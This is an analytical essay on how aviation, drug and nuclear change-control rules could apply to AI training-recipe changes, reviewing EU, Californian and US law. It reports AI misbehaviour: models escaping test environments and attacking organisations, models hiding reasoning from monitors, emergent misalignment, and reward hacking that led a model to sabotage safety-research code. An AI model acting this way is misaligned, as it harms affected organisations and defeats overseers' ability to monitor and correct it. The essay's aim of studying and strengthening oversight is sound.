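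Approvers also need enough independence to refuse. According to the newsletter *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, OpenAI merged safety and research under one vice-president, who reported to the chief research officer. OpenAI also had the schedule pressures that nuclear rules try to keep away from quality assurance staff. *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (New York Times, 2026) reports that two employees warned executives about weak security months before the company's models escaped from test environments and attacked other organisations. The executives told them the tests had to move quickly so that the models could be released on time.

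David Robinson, who led the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned and wrote in October that AI companies were not "nearly careful enough". According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), he called for the rigour of a nuclear plant and blamed the culture rather than a missing rule. OpenAI said it kept strengthening its safety and security practices.

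That month, OpenAI also dismissed three safety researchers, including Jasmine Wang, who had co-led its safety cases programme. In the open letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni denied wrongdoing and wrote that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. They urged the company to keep its promise to bring in outside auditors. Whatever the reasons for the dismissals, OpenAI's guidelines depend on employees willing to write a dissenting report about a colleague's run.

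Outsiders have less to lose by objecting. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors, including METR. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the agreements fell short of Altman's September pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees.

### Can anyone write a convincing safety case?

These proposals assume that reviewers can recognise a good safety case. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) thinks they can't yet do this for a model capable enough to be dangerous, because nobody knows, "even in theory", how to make a compelling case for one. Reviewers would therefore have to rely on unprincipled judgement. Westover expects that companies under strong pressure to continue would carry on dangerously "but now with a stamp of approval".

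An earlier paper helps to explain the difficulty. In *Safety Cases* (2024), Joshua Clymer and colleagues described four kinds of argument a developer could make. The developer could argue that:

- the model is incapable of causing a catastrophe
- safeguards would stop it if it tried
- it would not try, even if it could
- trustworthy AI advisers judge it to be safe.

The first argument is the easiest to test, but it stops working once a model becomes dangerous. To argue that safeguards would hold, developers can have testers play the part of a hostile model and try to defeat them. This works only if the testers are at least as good at defeating the safeguards as the model would be. The remaining arguments require a way to tell whether an AI is trustworthy or only appears to be, which researchers do not have.

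Westover's other main complaint is that blocking the deployment of dangerous models may stop a lab too late, and does nothing if someone steals the lab's methods in the meantime. This approach could also discourage companies from running tests that might reveal a danger. The point about deployment applies less to OpenAI's September guidelines, which call for a safety case during training, but the worry about rubber stamps applies to them in full.

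*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) acknowledges that the method is at an early stage, but argues that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy, which puts the burden of proof on them. It counts training and fine-tuning as development. Even an incomplete safety case can be useful, because the team has to write down assumptions that outsiders can challenge. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, want to rethink AI safety cases using the experience of safety-critical industries.

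That experience includes failures of the kind Westover fears. In 2006, a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. An independent adviser had supported the aircraft's recent safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the safety case had missed the key dangers and left many hazards unresolved. The people involved had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe, since it had flown for decades, and had treated the safety case as paperwork.

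Engineers understood aircraft fires far better than anyone understands misaligned AI, so immature science cannot have been the only problem. A dissenting report might have helped if its author had doubted the aircraft was safe and someone in authority had been willing to ground it.

Westover would rather slow development with rules that don't require judging a particular model. One option is to ban using any model for AI research until it is six months old, at least twice as long as Amodei's wait. Others are to ban research use of models made after January 2026 or to cap the computing power labs use for AI research. An inspector could enforce an age limit by checking a date, but the limit would delay safe and dangerous models equally, including any that could help with safety research.

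## When does the law treat a retrained model as a new one?

Any approval system needs a rule for when a change is large enough to require a new assessment. AI laws now have such rules, as do the regimes for aircraft, drugs and nuclear plants, but most of the AI rules take effect when a company releases a model, not when it alters the training recipe.

Suppose a lab releases a model, then repeats the last stage of reinforcement learning with new graders, using 2% of the computing power used to train the original. The new version scores the same on tests of ability, but it more often fails to say when it is uncertain, because the graders favoured confident answers. The EU's code of practice could cover this change if the lab notices it. A test based on computing power would miss it, and California largely lets the lab decide whether the model counts as new.

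### The same model or a new one

The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose AI models and puts extra duties on the most capable, called models with systemic risk. It presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how it treats modified models.

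The European Commission's AI Act guidelines, as quoted in PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, say that a model's lifecycle begins "at the start of the large pre-training run" and includes anything the same company does to the model afterwards. The law firm Orrick's summary, *EU Commission* (2025), says the result is "never a new model", even after fine-tuning for a special purpose. So under EU law, the lab with the new graders still has the same model. It is less clear whether a successor counts as a new model if it starts from an old model's weights and then goes through its own long training run, as NVIDIA's new Super model did.

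The position is different when another company does the retraining. That company becomes the provider of a new model if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* describes the Commission's rough test for this, which compares the computing power *C* used for the modification and for the original training:

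*C_modification > C_original / 3*

If the company cannot find out how much compute was used to train the original model, and that model has systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP. A company above the threshold has duties only for its modification. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says most fine-tuning will fall below the threshold.

The threshold is high enough to exclude nearly all training after pretraining. Olmo's fine-tuning and reinforcement learning together took about a fifth as long as the earlier stages. If another company had done all of this, it would probably not have counted as the provider of a new model. The retraining with new graders would have to be almost 17 times larger to reach the threshold.

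Computing power is easy to measure, but changes that use little of it can have large effects. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) cites research on ways to improve a model after its main training. Most of them raised test scores by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, although fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Removing a model's safeguards can also take little computing power, and a company can stop just below any threshold.

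Williams and colleagues suggest three questions for companies that modify someone else's model:

1. Do the rules already cover the original model?
2. Did the company knowingly alter the model's safeguards in a significant way?
3. Does the company have any other reason to believe the change could have created an unacceptable risk?

If the answer to the first question and either of the others is "yes", the company would have to register the change and show that the risk is still acceptable. For example, it could show that the original developer's safety case still holds or that it has added enough protection.

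The proposal draws on the tiers of change in aviation and drug regulation. An outside firm that wants to modify a certified aircraft needs a supplemental type certificate, which covers both the new part and its effect on the whole aircraft. Williams and colleagues similarly want regulators to judge changes to a model in context.

The paper's signs of unacceptable risk include a warning from the original developer, much better performance on dangerous tasks, and heavy use of computing power. The grader example would have none of these signs, so the third question would help only if someone had tested the model's honesty. The paper also leaves out developers that modify their own models, on the assumption that other rules will cover them.

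### When a lab has to update its risk report

In the EU, those other rules are mainly in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary way for companies to comply with the Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part on systemic risk, which the chairs of the drafting group expected to apply to about 5 to 15 companies.

Before releasing a model, a company that has signed the code carries out a full risk assessment and sends a Model Report to the EU's AI Office. In the report, the company has to justify why the risks are acceptable and list the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. It also describes how it trained the model and whether it uses the model to develop or evaluate other models, and outlines the techniques it intends to use on the model over the next six months. This outline is a little like the FDA's predetermined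 change plans, but the AI Office does not approve it and it contains no tests that the changed model must pass.

The company must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification has been "materially undermined". The code gives these examples:

- One of the conditions listed in the report has come about.
- The model's capabilities, propensities (how it tends to behave) or affordances (such as the tools it can use) have changed materially, for instance through further post-training.
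- People are using the model in materially different ways.
- The model, or a similar one, has been involved in a serious incident or near miss.
- New findings suggest that the original assessment was materially inaccurate.

If the company changed the model deliberately and wants to release it, it must first complete a new full assessment and update the report. In other cases it has a "reasonable" time to do so. Its most capable models need an updated report at least every six months, unless they have not changed, a more capable model is less than a month away, or they qualify as similarly safe to an earlier model. Each update includes a log of what changed in the report and why.

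Further post-training changed one of the model's propensities, which fits the code's own examples well. The lab might still argue that the change is not material. The code is about large-scale dangers such as cyberattacks, weapons, mass manipulation and loss of human control, and a model that hides its doubts may not make any of these more likely. But the code lists misalignment and a tendency to deceive among the sources of such risks.

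The lab also needs a reason to suspect a change. The code requires lighter tests throughout development, at trigger points that the lab chooses and justifies, such as a date, an amount of training compute or the end of a training stage. A lab could make every new grader a trigger point, but the code does not require it to.

Two other commitments apply before release. A company may continue developing a model only if it has judged the risks acceptable. It must also review its whole safety framework if it plans to materially change how it develops models and the change could foreseeably make the risks unacceptable. Replacing human graders with AI graders throughout a training recipe might require this review, but swapping one AI grader for another probably would not.

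OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* shows how one company applies the code. It repeats the duty to update a report when the justification no longer holds, but its example of further post-training mentions only changed capabilities. Its six-month rule is also narrower than the code's. The code lets a company skip the update if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances "have not changed", whereas OpenAI says it will not consider an update necessary if capabilities "have not materially changed". Under that wording, a model that had become less honest but no more capable could go without a six-monthly update. The general duty to update would still apply if OpenAI thought the change had undermined its justification.

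### Models that are "similarly safe or safer"

The code also lets companies do less work on a model that closely resembles one they have already assessed. This is a looser version of the comparability rules for biological medicines. A model counts as "similarly safe or safer" for a given risk if it meets three conditions:

- The company foresees no materially different way for the harm to happen.
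- The model scores no higher than the earlier one on quick tests of general ability and of the abilities relevant to that risk. The company can ignore small increases that do not materially raise the risk.
- The company knows of no difference in capabilities, propensities or safeguards that could foreseeably raise the risk by a material amount.

The earlier model must have gone through the full assessment or been on the market before the code came out in July 2025. If that model later turns out to be less safe than the company thought, the company has six months to find another model for comparison or do the work it skipped.

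If a model qualifies as similarly safe for a particular risk, the company does not have to bring in independent evaluators for that risk or give outside researchers free access to study it. If the model qualifies for every risk, the company can also skip the six-monthly update. The company must justify the classification in its report and leave a safety margin for uncertainty.

Drug makers are supposed to go beyond routine tests in such comparisons. But the code's quick tests measure only ability, and a company has to consider only the differences in behaviour it knows about. The retrained model would pass the tests, and if the lab had never checked how the model expresses doubt, it could in good faith classify the model as similarly safe. It would then not need the independent evaluators, who might have found the problem.

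### "Substantial modification" and smaller updates

The AI Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, such as software used in hiring, education or policing. These rules apply to finished systems used for a particular purpose, including those that contain a general-purpose model. Before selling a system, the provider must show that it meets requirements on matters such as accuracy, security and human oversight. As Ferrario and Hatherley explain, the provider must repeat this assessment after a "substantial modification", which is either a change to the system's intended purpose or a change that the provider did not foresee in the original assessment and that affects compliance with the requirements. For systems that keep learning, changes that the provider planned and documented in the original assessment do not count as substantial modifications.

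Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission Draft Guidelines High Risk AI Systems* reports a May 2026 agreement in principle to delay the duties for many high-risk systems, including hiring software, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

Suppose a recruitment company's screening tool runs on the retrained model. If the model does not report its uncertainty, staff may overrule it less often, which would weaken human oversight. That could amount to a substantial modification, but the company would first have to find out that the lab had changed its graders.

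Many updates are too small to require a new assessment but still change how people should use a system. Ferrario and Hatherley give the example of software that advises hospital doctors whether to treat a stroke patient on site, transfer them or keep them under observation. New scanner software alters the images, so the developer retrains the model on recent ones. Overall accuracy rises slightly, but the advice changes for some elderly patients, and a doctor who doesn't know this keeps a patient under observation who should have been transferred. The developer can show that the system stayed within its assessment, and the hospital can show that it trained its staff, but neither can show that the doctor knew about the change.

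Their solution is to score the system regularly on several qualities, such as accuracy and robustness, and to tell users when the scores have moved too far. If **m**(*t*) is the list of scores at time *t*, *t_0* is the date the system went into use and *t_i* is the date of an update, the developer discloses the update when

*Δ(**m**(t_0), **m**(t_i)) > ε*

Here *Δ* measures the distance between the two lists, for example by adding up the differences between corresponding scores, and *ε* is a threshold chosen for that use. Suppose the threshold is 0.05 and one score falls by 0.02 in each of three updates while the others stay the same. The third update brings the total to 0.06 and triggers a notice. A rule that compared each version only with the previous one would miss this change because each update moves the score by only 0.02. The nuclear rule on minimal increases has the same weakness.

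A drawback of the fixed starting point is that once a system has moved past the threshold, every later update triggers another notice unless the system moves back or the developer resets the baseline. The formula also covers only the qualities that someone measures. It would pick up the effect of the new graders if one of the scores measured how well the model expresses doubt.

### California and New York

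California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". The law covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It does not define "substantially modified", but it requires a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how it decides when a modification is substantial enough to need a report.

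A nuclear operator also judges its own changes, but it must use the regulator's eight questions, whereas each large developer in California writes its own criteria. The lab in the example could decide that only a gain in capability counts as substantial and release the retrained model without a new report. OpenAI's governance framework, which it uses to comply with the California law, does not contain the phrase "substantially modified". Under the nearest passage, the release of an updated model, or reason to believe its risks have materially changed, may lead to lighter tests.

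A developer must publish a transparency report only when it makes the model available to others. If it kept the retrained model for its own staff, it would not need to publish one, even if it used the model to grade its successor. Large developers must still send the state regular summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use.

New York lawmakers amended the RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, to follow California's law closely. Like that law, it requires a report for a new or substantially modified model. A lab that could avoid a report in California could probably avoid one in New York for the same reason.

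### Proposals in Congress

By early December 2026, members of the US Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, none of which had become law. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, compared them that month in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up model evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in how much they would regulate a lab's work before it releases a model.

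Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Such a requirement needs a rule for retrained versions, or a lab could get a model approved and then change its behaviour by retraining it. Even with that rule, the government would review a model only after its training was complete.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The regulator could still block the retrained model if an evaluation showed it was dangerous, but a model that merely leaves its uncertainty unstated more often would probably not count as dangerous.

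The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, comes closest to regulating training. It would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, but this would not affect a change that left capabilities the same. It would also put government evaluators inside AI companies. If they had access to training records, they could learn of the new graders before the lab released the model, though they would still have to recognise that the change mattered. Most of the Act's measures would not take effect until 18 months after it became law.

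## What would the three regimes demand of an AI lab?

No AI law or bill described so far would make a lab get approval before changing a training recipe. David Robinson, a former OpenAI safety leader, called for nuclear-style rigour in *The Atlantic* (Constantin, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, 2026). Turning that call into rules would require deciding which training runs to cover and then working out what the older regimes imply for them. The three stages, seven demands and nine screening questions that follow are inferences from aviation, drug and nuclear practice, and no regulator has adopted them. Any statement about how a regime "would" treat a training change is also an inference.

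### How the older industries treat experiments

Aircraft designers have to test new designs in flight before anyone can approve them, so the FAA issues experimental certificates. The eCFR's *Issue of experimental airworthiness certificates* lists research and development among the permitted purposes, including tests of new design concepts, equipment and operating techniques. Another purpose is showing that an aircraft complies with the regulations. CustomsMobile's *Issue of experimental airworthiness certificates*, a fuller copy of the rule, includes flights "to substantiate major design changes" under this purpose.

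The certificate restricts what the owner can do with the aircraft:

- Nobody may use it for any other purpose, or carry people or goods for payment. It must stay in an area assigned by the FAA until someone has shown that it is controllable and has no hazardous characteristics (LegalFix's *Aircraft having experimental certificates*).
- It must display the word "EXPERIMENTAL" by the door or the seats. It needs specific permission to fly over densely populated areas or at night, according to Angle of Attack's *FAR Decoded*.
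- A certificate for research or for showing compliance lasts three years at most before renewal, as CustomsMobile's copy of the rules on duration states.

Reigel, in *Understanding Experimental Aircraft Limitations*, warns that breaking the limits can have consequences for the pilot, the owner and the aircraft's certificate.

Drug companies also have to make medicines for trials before they have settled the manufacturing process. Since 2008, the FDA has exempted most drugs for phase 1 trials, the first tests in people, from its detailed manufacturing regulations. These trials usually involve 20 to 80 people. Companies still have a general legal duty to follow good manufacturing practice, and the FDA recommends that they use written procedures and controlled ingredients, keep accurate records and make someone responsible for quality. They must also send the FDA their plans and wait 30 days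 before the first trial.

The detailed regulations apply from phase 2, which can involve several hundred people. If the company later runs another phase 1 trial of the same drug, those batches have to meet them too.

Nuclear power plants have no such exemption. Section 50.59 covers "changes, tests, and experiments", so an operator that wants to run an experiment outside its safety analysis has to answer the same eight questions as it would for a new pump. The NRC regulates research reactors less strictly, because the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 requires it to impose only the minimum regulation needed for safety and security. The research reactor at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, among the largest that the NRC licenses, produces 20 megawatts of heat, while a large power reactor produces more than 3,000.

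The Chernobyl accident shows why an experiment on a full-size plant needs a proper review. It began in 1986 during a test of whether a turbine could briefly power the cooling pumps as it slowed down. The plant's managers regarded this as an electrical test, and neither the reactor's designers nor the nuclear regulator approved it.

### Which training runs to cover

Aviation and drug regulators accept less evidence about an experimental product because few people are exposed to it. For a training run, exposure depends mostly on where the model and its outputs go next, which suggests three stages.

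- A disposable experiment produces a model that the lab studies and then discards. The model's weights, writing and grades never enter another model's training. People can still use what they learned, so most of the small data trials behind Olmo would qualify.
- A feeder run produces a model that will supply weights, data or grades to later models. It also covers a model that staff or AI agents will use to build its successors.
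- A released model is available to people outside the lab.

Disposable experiments would need no sign-off for individual changes, but they would need an automatic log, a label, an expiry date and an isolated computing environment. Isolation corresponds to the assigned flying area in aviation, and OpenAI already applies a version of it. Its training jobs stop automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

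A capable model can do harm even if the lab intends to delete it the next day. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 requires safeguards during development once a model reaches its "Critical" level of capability, regardless of release plans. An experiment on such a model should have controls closer to those for a power reactor than to those for a small research reactor.

The exemption should also end as soon as anyone reuses the results. If a researcher found that a discarded model was unusually good at grading essays, the lab would have to assess it as a feeder model before using it to grade answers in a feeder run. If the records were too incomplete for that assessment, the lab would have to train the model again. As with the phase 1 exemption, the lab could not return the model to the lighter treatment afterwards.

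OpenAI's three stages depend mainly on who uses the model. A model that grades another model's answers could count as research at OpenAI, even though it affects a successor, if no employee uses it for ordinary work. For models in internal use, OpenAI's governance framework covers only the risks from models getting around oversight.

The main approval would therefore come before a feeder run starts. Westover compares checks at deployment to braking only when the car is near the edge of a cliff. Earlier approval partly addresses that worry, but not Westover's other one, that someone could steal the recipe.

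Access within the lab can grow in steps, as it does in drug trials from phase 1 to phase 3. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes giving staff limited access to a model built for very long tasks. This use exposed failures that the existing tests had missed, so the company suspended access. It turned the failures into new tests, improved the training and monitoring, and then restored limited access. Starting with 50 users would probably have exposed the same problems at less risk than giving access to a whole company.

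### A complete baseline

All three regimes start from an approved record. For AI training, the record would have to cover every part of the recipe, from the data to the graders, and every helper model that writes or scores anything. It should also include the changes engineers make during a run.

Deciding what to leave out is harder. *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (Long, 2026) explains that safety engineers begin by drawing a boundary around the system. If the boundary is too narrow, nobody deals with the risks just outside it, and if it is too wide, the engineers become responsible for things they cannot control. When a lab uses another company's model to grade answers, it is hard to say whether that model belongs inside the boundary, because the lab chose it but does not know how it was trained.

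A lab can store a hash of each of its own files and of any outside model whose weights it has downloaded. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the contents. But the lab may have access to some models only through their owner's service, and Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that the owner may update them without notice. For these models, the lab would have to save every answer it used and regularly repeat a fixed set of questions to see whether the model had changed.

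A nuclear-style baseline would also include the requirements. A lab might have a requirement that graders never see the model's reasoning, a configuration file meant to enforce it, and a log of what the graders received. Someone has to check that all three agree. Under OpenAI's September guidelines, as summarised by Wallstreetcn, auditors should have enough access to verify what a safety case claims, and internal oversight bodies such as the Safety and Security Committee should be able to read it, which is a step towards such a check.

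### Nine screening questions

A written classification test prevents the person who wants a change from simply deciding that it is minor. The nuclear questions adapt fairly well to training, provided the lab has a safety case to compare the change with. The first eight questions here follow the nuclear ones in order.

1. Could a kind of misbehaviour that the safety case already covers become more frequent, by more than a stated amount?
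2. Could a safeguard, such as a monitor or a sandbox, become more likely to fail, by more than a stated amount?
3. Could the known misbehaviour do more harm, for instance because the model will have more tools?
4. Could the failure of a safeguard do more harm?
5. Could the change create a kind of failure that nobody has assessed?
6. Could it make a safeguard fail in a way that nobody has assessed? For example, a monitor might report nothing because the model has learned to hide its reasoning.
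7. Does it weaken a limit that earlier approvals relied on, such as keeping graders away from the model's reasoning?
8. Does it alter the safety tests, or the way the lab interprets them?
9. Does it let one model influence another by a route that the safety case does not cover?

The last question is new, because a reactor does not help to build the next reactor. A "yes" to any of the nine questions would make the change major. The team would also write down its answers for minor changes, so that an auditor could later check a sample.

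Almost any change could create a new failure, so read literally, question 5 would almost always get a "yes". The nuclear industry's guidance avoids this by counting only new accidents that are about as likely as those already in the safety analysis. A lab could ask for a plausible route from the change to the failure, described in a sentence or two. Questions 7 and 8 concern the lab's own records. A team that cannot answer them does not know its baseline well enough, so "don't know" should count as "yes".

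The "stated amount" in the first two questions also has to be something the lab can measure. If a model misbehaves at rate *p₁* before a change and *p₂* after it, the number of test conversations needed with each version is roughly

*n ≈ 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²*

If a model misbehaves in 1% of conversations, a lab would need about 163,000 conversations per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 1.1% at the usual 5% significance level. That is a 10% relative increase, the nuclear guidance's limit for accident frequency. To detect a doubling, the limit for equipment malfunctions, the lab would need about 2,300. If the model misbehaves only once in 10,000 conversations, detecting even a doubling takes about 235,000. Labs can automate short conversations on that scale, but probably not tasks that take an agent several hours each. They would therefore often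 be unable to enforce a 10% threshold by testing.

The labs' published rules contain nothing comparable. The closest is OpenAI's duty to revise its model reports, which a riskier new integration can also trigger, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*.

### Impact analysis and an outside approver

The impact analysis comes from aviation. It would list the parts of the training recipe that the change alters, then everything that depends on them: abilities that the removed tasks had trained, safeguards that rely on the model behaving a certain way, and later models that will inherit the result. A reviewer would have to confirm that the list is complete.

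The team should also repeat each earlier test or explain why the old result still holds. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey on robots, argues that evidence from one configuration cannot be presumed valid after a material change. Saying that the change is small would not be enough, since even a one-line change to a grader can be material.

Someone outside the training team would then decide. The drug regime has the clearest model, because a quality unit can reject a procedure by itself. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations. Under the 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leaders can reject them, and a board committee oversees the leaders' decisions. The vetoes in OpenAI's September guidelines come closer to a quality unit's power. METR found that early safety policies expressed an intention to explore oversight by boards or outsiders.

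An approver outside the team could still work for the same company, as nuclear design checkers often do. That saves time, but it gives little protection if the approver fears the consequences of refusing, as Korbak et al. say their former colleagues now do. A lab would need to protect approvers from being fired or losing pay for refusing, and to record refusals where the board can see them.

### Comparing the new model with the old one

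A lab could compare models before and after a change, as drug makers do with their products. It would write down the acceptable range for each score before training, test behaviours that nobody meant to change, and measure important behaviours in more than one way. For honesty, it could ask questions with known answers, set long tasks in which the model could exaggerate its progress, and read the model's reasoning.

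Lee and colleagues identify a weakness in such comparisons, which is that AI developers often argue a system is no worse than a baseline that nobody formally certified. The earlier version of a medicine has at least been through clinical trials. So a lab would also need some fixed limits that no new model could exceed even if the old one did, such as a maximum rate at which a model disables monitors.

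The comparison requires the finished frontier model, so the lab must complete the training run first, just as a drug maker must produce full-scale batches before it can test them. Drug makers can produce these batches before they have permission to sell them. An equivalent rule for training would require one sign-off to start the run and another to use the model. Until the second sign-off, nobody could use the model to generate data or grades.

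Smaller runs are the best evidence available for the first sign-off. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes how OpenAI used smaller runs to study model behaviour and test its safeguards while its largest planned run was on hold.

### Routine changes and recalls

If every repaired practice task needed two sign-offs, a lab would either stop repairing tasks or stop filling in the forms. With a plan modeled on the FDA's predetermined change plans, a lab could instead get one approval for a described kind of change. The plan would set the checks each change must pass and limit how many changes can accumulate before the next full comparison. The description would have to be as specific as "Replace coding tasks that have faulty test cases, using the same grader", rather than "Improve the task pool". Nobody could use a plan to alter a safety test or the plan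 itself.

The closest parallel to tracing is the drug recall. A US drug manufacturer must be able to readily find out where each lot went so that it can recall a bad one. Alenezi describes AI lineage systems that trace a prediction back to the exact code, data and run that produced it. Recalling a faulty model requires following the same links in the other direction, from the model to everything it influenced.

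Unregistered uses are the hardest to find. Alenezi lists "undeclared consumers", systems that rely on a model's output without the knowledge of the model's owners, among the known maintenance problems of machine learning. A researcher who copies 5,000 good answers into a spreadsheet and later trains on them has created an undeclared consumer. The lab could prevent most cases by refusing to start a feeder run on data without a recorded origin.

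### What labs are known to do

The first two columns of this table are inferences from the older regimes. The third covers only public information, most of it from OpenAI. Labs may do more internally.

| Demand | Main source | Publicly known practice |
|---|---|---|
| Complete recorded baseline | All three | The Allen Institute publishes the data, code and logs for Olmo. Wallstreetcn reports that OpenAI wants tamper-proof records of agents' actions. No frontier lab has published a full inventory of its recipe. |
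| Written classification test | Nuclear, aviation | Labs have used thresholds for retesting models. None has published a test for recipe changes. |
| Impact analysis | Aviation | OpenAI wants safety documentation for each frontier reinforcement-learning run, but has not described an analysis for each change. |
| Approver outside the training team | Drugs, nuclear | OpenAI was introducing a dissenting report and individual vetoes for runs in September. |
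| Comparison with the previous model | Drugs | Developers compare benchmark scores. The EU code has a looser "similarly safe or safer" test. |
| Pre-agreed plan for routine changes | Drugs and medical devices | Companies that sign the EU code outline their planned techniques for six months, without pass marks. |
| Tracing what a faulty model touched | Drug recalls | IT之家 reports that OpenAI wants to identify all such uses. NVIDIA names many of the models that supplied its data. |

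### The 3% change under each regime

The earlier hypothetical proposal, in which an AI agent wants to replace 3% of the reinforcement-learning tasks, left out most of what a reviewer would need. Suppose the agent supplies the missing details. It will remove 3,100 older coding tasks from a pool of about 105,000 and write both the replacements and the programs that grade them. The resulting model will help train its successor, so the training run is a feeder run. The small trial that showed the two-point gain was a disposable experiment and needed no approval.

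This change would probably be major under aviation's "no appreciable effect" test, because it is meant to make the model noticeably better at coding. It would probably not be "significant" unless an earlier approval had assumed that people wrote the tasks.

The engineers would need an impact analysis and would have to repeat the affected tests and either qualify the task-writing agent as a tool or check its work. Checking all 3,100 tasks at ten minutes each would take one person about 517 hours, or 13 weeks. The regulator, or an employee authorised to act for it, would sign, and the rules set no deadline for an answer. The record would be a new baseline that links each task to the requirement it serves.

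A drug regulator would treat the tasks like an ingredient from a new supplier. Since they act directly on the weights and the lab knows little about their side effects, the first such change would probably need prior approval. The quality unit would sign first, then the regulator, whose review would take about four months at the FDA's usual pace. In the meantime, the lab could train the model but not use it. As evidence, the lab would compare the full-size model with its predecessor on much more than coding and put the report in the file.

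Under the nuclear rules, the result would depend on the lab's existing safety case. If it already covered machine-written tasks and the checks they must pass, the engineers might answer "no" to every question. A second engineer would then check their work, and the lab could start within days. The regulator would receive a summary up to two years later, and the lab would keep the written evaluation for as long as its licence lasted.

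But here the agent also wrote the graders. A faulty grader can reward wrong answers, and a model rewarded this way may learn to look for such faults. The answer to question 1 could therefore be "yes", as could the answer to question 7 if earlier approvals relied on human-written graders. The lab would then need approval before training. The NRC has long aimed to complete most licence amendments within a year.

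So the same 3,100 tasks could take a few days or a year. The regimes also differ on what a company can do while it waits for approval. An aircraft maker can test-fly the change and a drug company can produce batches, but a nuclear operator cannot make the change at all, because the plant could harm people nearby as soon as it runs. For most models, I would follow the drug rule and let the lab train while it waits. The nuclear rule is safer for a model that might break out of its sandbox during training, and OpenAI followed that pattern when it held its largest run.

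A lab could combine the three by treating the first batch of machine-written tasks as a major change, with a full comparison before anyone uses the model. If the model passes, the approver could then accept a plan for similar swaps, under which people check a sample of the tasks and the lab replaces no more than, say, 10% of the pool between full comparisons. The cap matters because small swaps add up. If an agent replaced a random 3% of the pool every week, only half of the original tasks would remain after 23 weeks. With the cap, the lab would have to do another full comparison before the fourth swap, which would raise the share replaced from 8.7% to 11.5%.

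## Can anyone tell in advance which recipe changes matter?

Sorting changes into major and minor works only if someone can estimate a change's effects before making it. An engineer who moves an aircraft's engine can calculate the new forces on the wing. Lee and colleagues argue that safety cases in aerospace and nuclear power depend on this kind of predictability, because engineers build those systems to a specification and can identify the hazards systematically. Language model developers choose the data, tasks and graders, but find out after training what the model can do and how it behaves.

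Without a theory connecting the recipe to the model's behaviour, a team may answer "no" to a screening question only because it cannot imagine how the change could do harm. Boeing misjudged its change to MCAS, but engineers had the means to work out what a faulty sensor would do. Nobody can work out the effects of most training changes in this way, and experiments since 2025 suggest that expert intuition is a poor substitute.

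### Narrow training with broad effects

In February 2025, Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues reported an effect they called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with code and the answer contained an undisclosed security flaw. Then they asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to programming. On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, for instance that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o never did. On a wider set of questions chosen in advance, the rate was about 6%.

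In a control experiment, the answers contained the same flawed code, but the user requested it for a security class. The model trained on these answers stayed almost entirely aligned. A reviewer who read only the answers could not have told the harmful dataset from the harmless one. Before publishing, the researchers showed other specialists a list of possible results, and the specialists rated the real ones as highly surprising.

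Other groups soon produced the effect with different data. Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports tips, and got misaligned answers up to 40% of the time. OpenAI's researchers mixed wrong answers with correct ones and found that misalignment appeared once 25% to 75% of the examples were wrong, depending on the subject. By those figures, replacing 3% of a dataset with faulty examples would probably be harmless when fine-tuning on fixed answers. The figures may not apply to reinforcement learning, where a model can discover one faulty grader and exploit it repeatedly.

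Anthropic studied that situation in November 2025. Its researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat at coding tasks, then trained it on real tasks from Anthropic's recipe with graders they knew it could exploit. Once the model learned to cheat, it also behaved worse on tests unrelated to those tasks. When the researchers had it work on code for their safety research, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. They then added a line to the training instructions saying that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model cheated as much as before, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90% after a change that most reviewers would class as minor.

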